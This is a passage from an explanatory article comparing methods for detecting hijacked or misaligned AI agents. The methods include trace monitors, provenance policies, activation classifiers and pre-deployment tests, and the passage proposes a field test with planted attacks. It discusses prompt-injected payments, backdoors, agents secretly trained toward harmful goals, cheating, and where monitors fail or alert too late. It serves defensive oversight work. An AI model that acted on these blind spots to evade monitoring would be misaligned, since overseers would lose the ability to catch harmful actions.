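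Even very different methods can raise false alarms on the same harmless event. If Priya really does email the company a new account number, a baseline can flag the honest payment because the recipient is new, a provenance policy can flag it because the account number came from an untrusted email, and a monitor given only the manager's request can flag it because the change may look unauthorized. To find out how independent the methods are, a company has to run them on the same harmless sessions and count how often their false alarms coincide.

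A team can also combine evidence over time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal, though waiting can't stop a single irreversible payment.

### The signals side by side

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | Compromised agents | Misaligned agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt baseline | Clean past traces for each job | Investigating harmless changes | If the attack changes a recorded feature | Only if the misbehavior is unusual for the agent |
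| Comparing the trace with the task | The full trace, the task and the rules | Extra model calls and access to private content | Yes | If the harm breaks the task or the rules |
| Activation classifier | The model's activations or a similar open model | Collecting matched training examples | Detects planted text, not obedience to it | Not if the agent has read no planted text |
| Provenance policy | Reliable labels on all data, including memory | Blocked legitimate tasks | Yes, when untrusted data influences an action | Little, unless it also limits permissions |
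| Live counterfactual check | A way to rerun a step safely | Extra model calls and delay | Yes | Rarely |
| Counterfactual tests before use | Realistic simulations and many runs | Researchers' time | Only a backdoor whose trigger the test includes | Yes, for the tendencies tested |

Only comparing an agent's actions with its assigned task covers both compromised and misaligned agents fairly directly, but this depends on clear instructions and a capable monitor. It may also require reading employees' emails and documents. In the Trellix survey, 46 percent of security chiefs named privacy, legal and compliance limits as a barrier to detecting insider incidents, more than named any other barrier.

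When misbehavior is rare, baselines and trace monitors take up analysts' time with false alarms. A provenance policy instead blocks honest work, which may be worse than an unread alert if the agent's job is urgent. Tests before deployment largely avoid the problem, because researchers can put an agent in a tempting situation hundreds of times instead of waiting for one to occur. But those tests estimate only how the agent behaves in that situation, not how often the situation arises at work.

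### A field test that could rank them

No existing test compares all these methods on the same sessions. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) scores language model monitors on both misses and false alarms, but it uses prepared cases. Abbasi and colleagues left out MELON because it reruns the live agent, while their detectors score recorded traces. Provenance systems are also hard to test on recorded traces because nobody can reliably add their labels after a run.

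A fair test would therefore need to equip agents with all the methods before they start work. Several companies could run them on ordinary jobs for a few months and collect about a million sessions. Each detector would monitor without blocking anything, so that it didn't stop an attack before the others could detect it. The planted attacks would need to use simulated accounts and files to prevent real harm.

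Independent testers would plant both hijacks and misaligned behavior without telling the security teams when. About 200 cases of each kind would distinguish an 80 percent detection rate from a 90 percent one, by the formula used earlier for counterfactual tests. The attackers should know how the detectors work and have time to adapt. For misaligned behavior, the testers could use models that other researchers had secretly trained to pursue a harmful goal, as well as naturally occurring cheating.

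Every detector would have the same alert limit, such as 100 per million sessions, and its main score would be the number of planted cases it caught within that limit. A second score would measure how much honest work it would have blocked or delayed. Investigators would also read a random sample of sessions that no detector had flagged. This could reveal common cheating, but probably not a hijack that occurs once in 10,000 sessions.

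Evaluations should also consider when a monitor raises an alert. Pramod and colleagues give a monitor credit only if its first alert comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the action that completes the harm. In their prompt injection traces, that window typically lasted two messages. A monitor that reviews sessions overnight could score well on detection but alert too late to stop any harmful payments.

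The test should follow each alert until somebody acts on it, because OpenAI's responders saw a real warning in June and let the agents continue. Repeating the test after the companies change their agents' models and tools would show which detectors still work without weeks of retraining.
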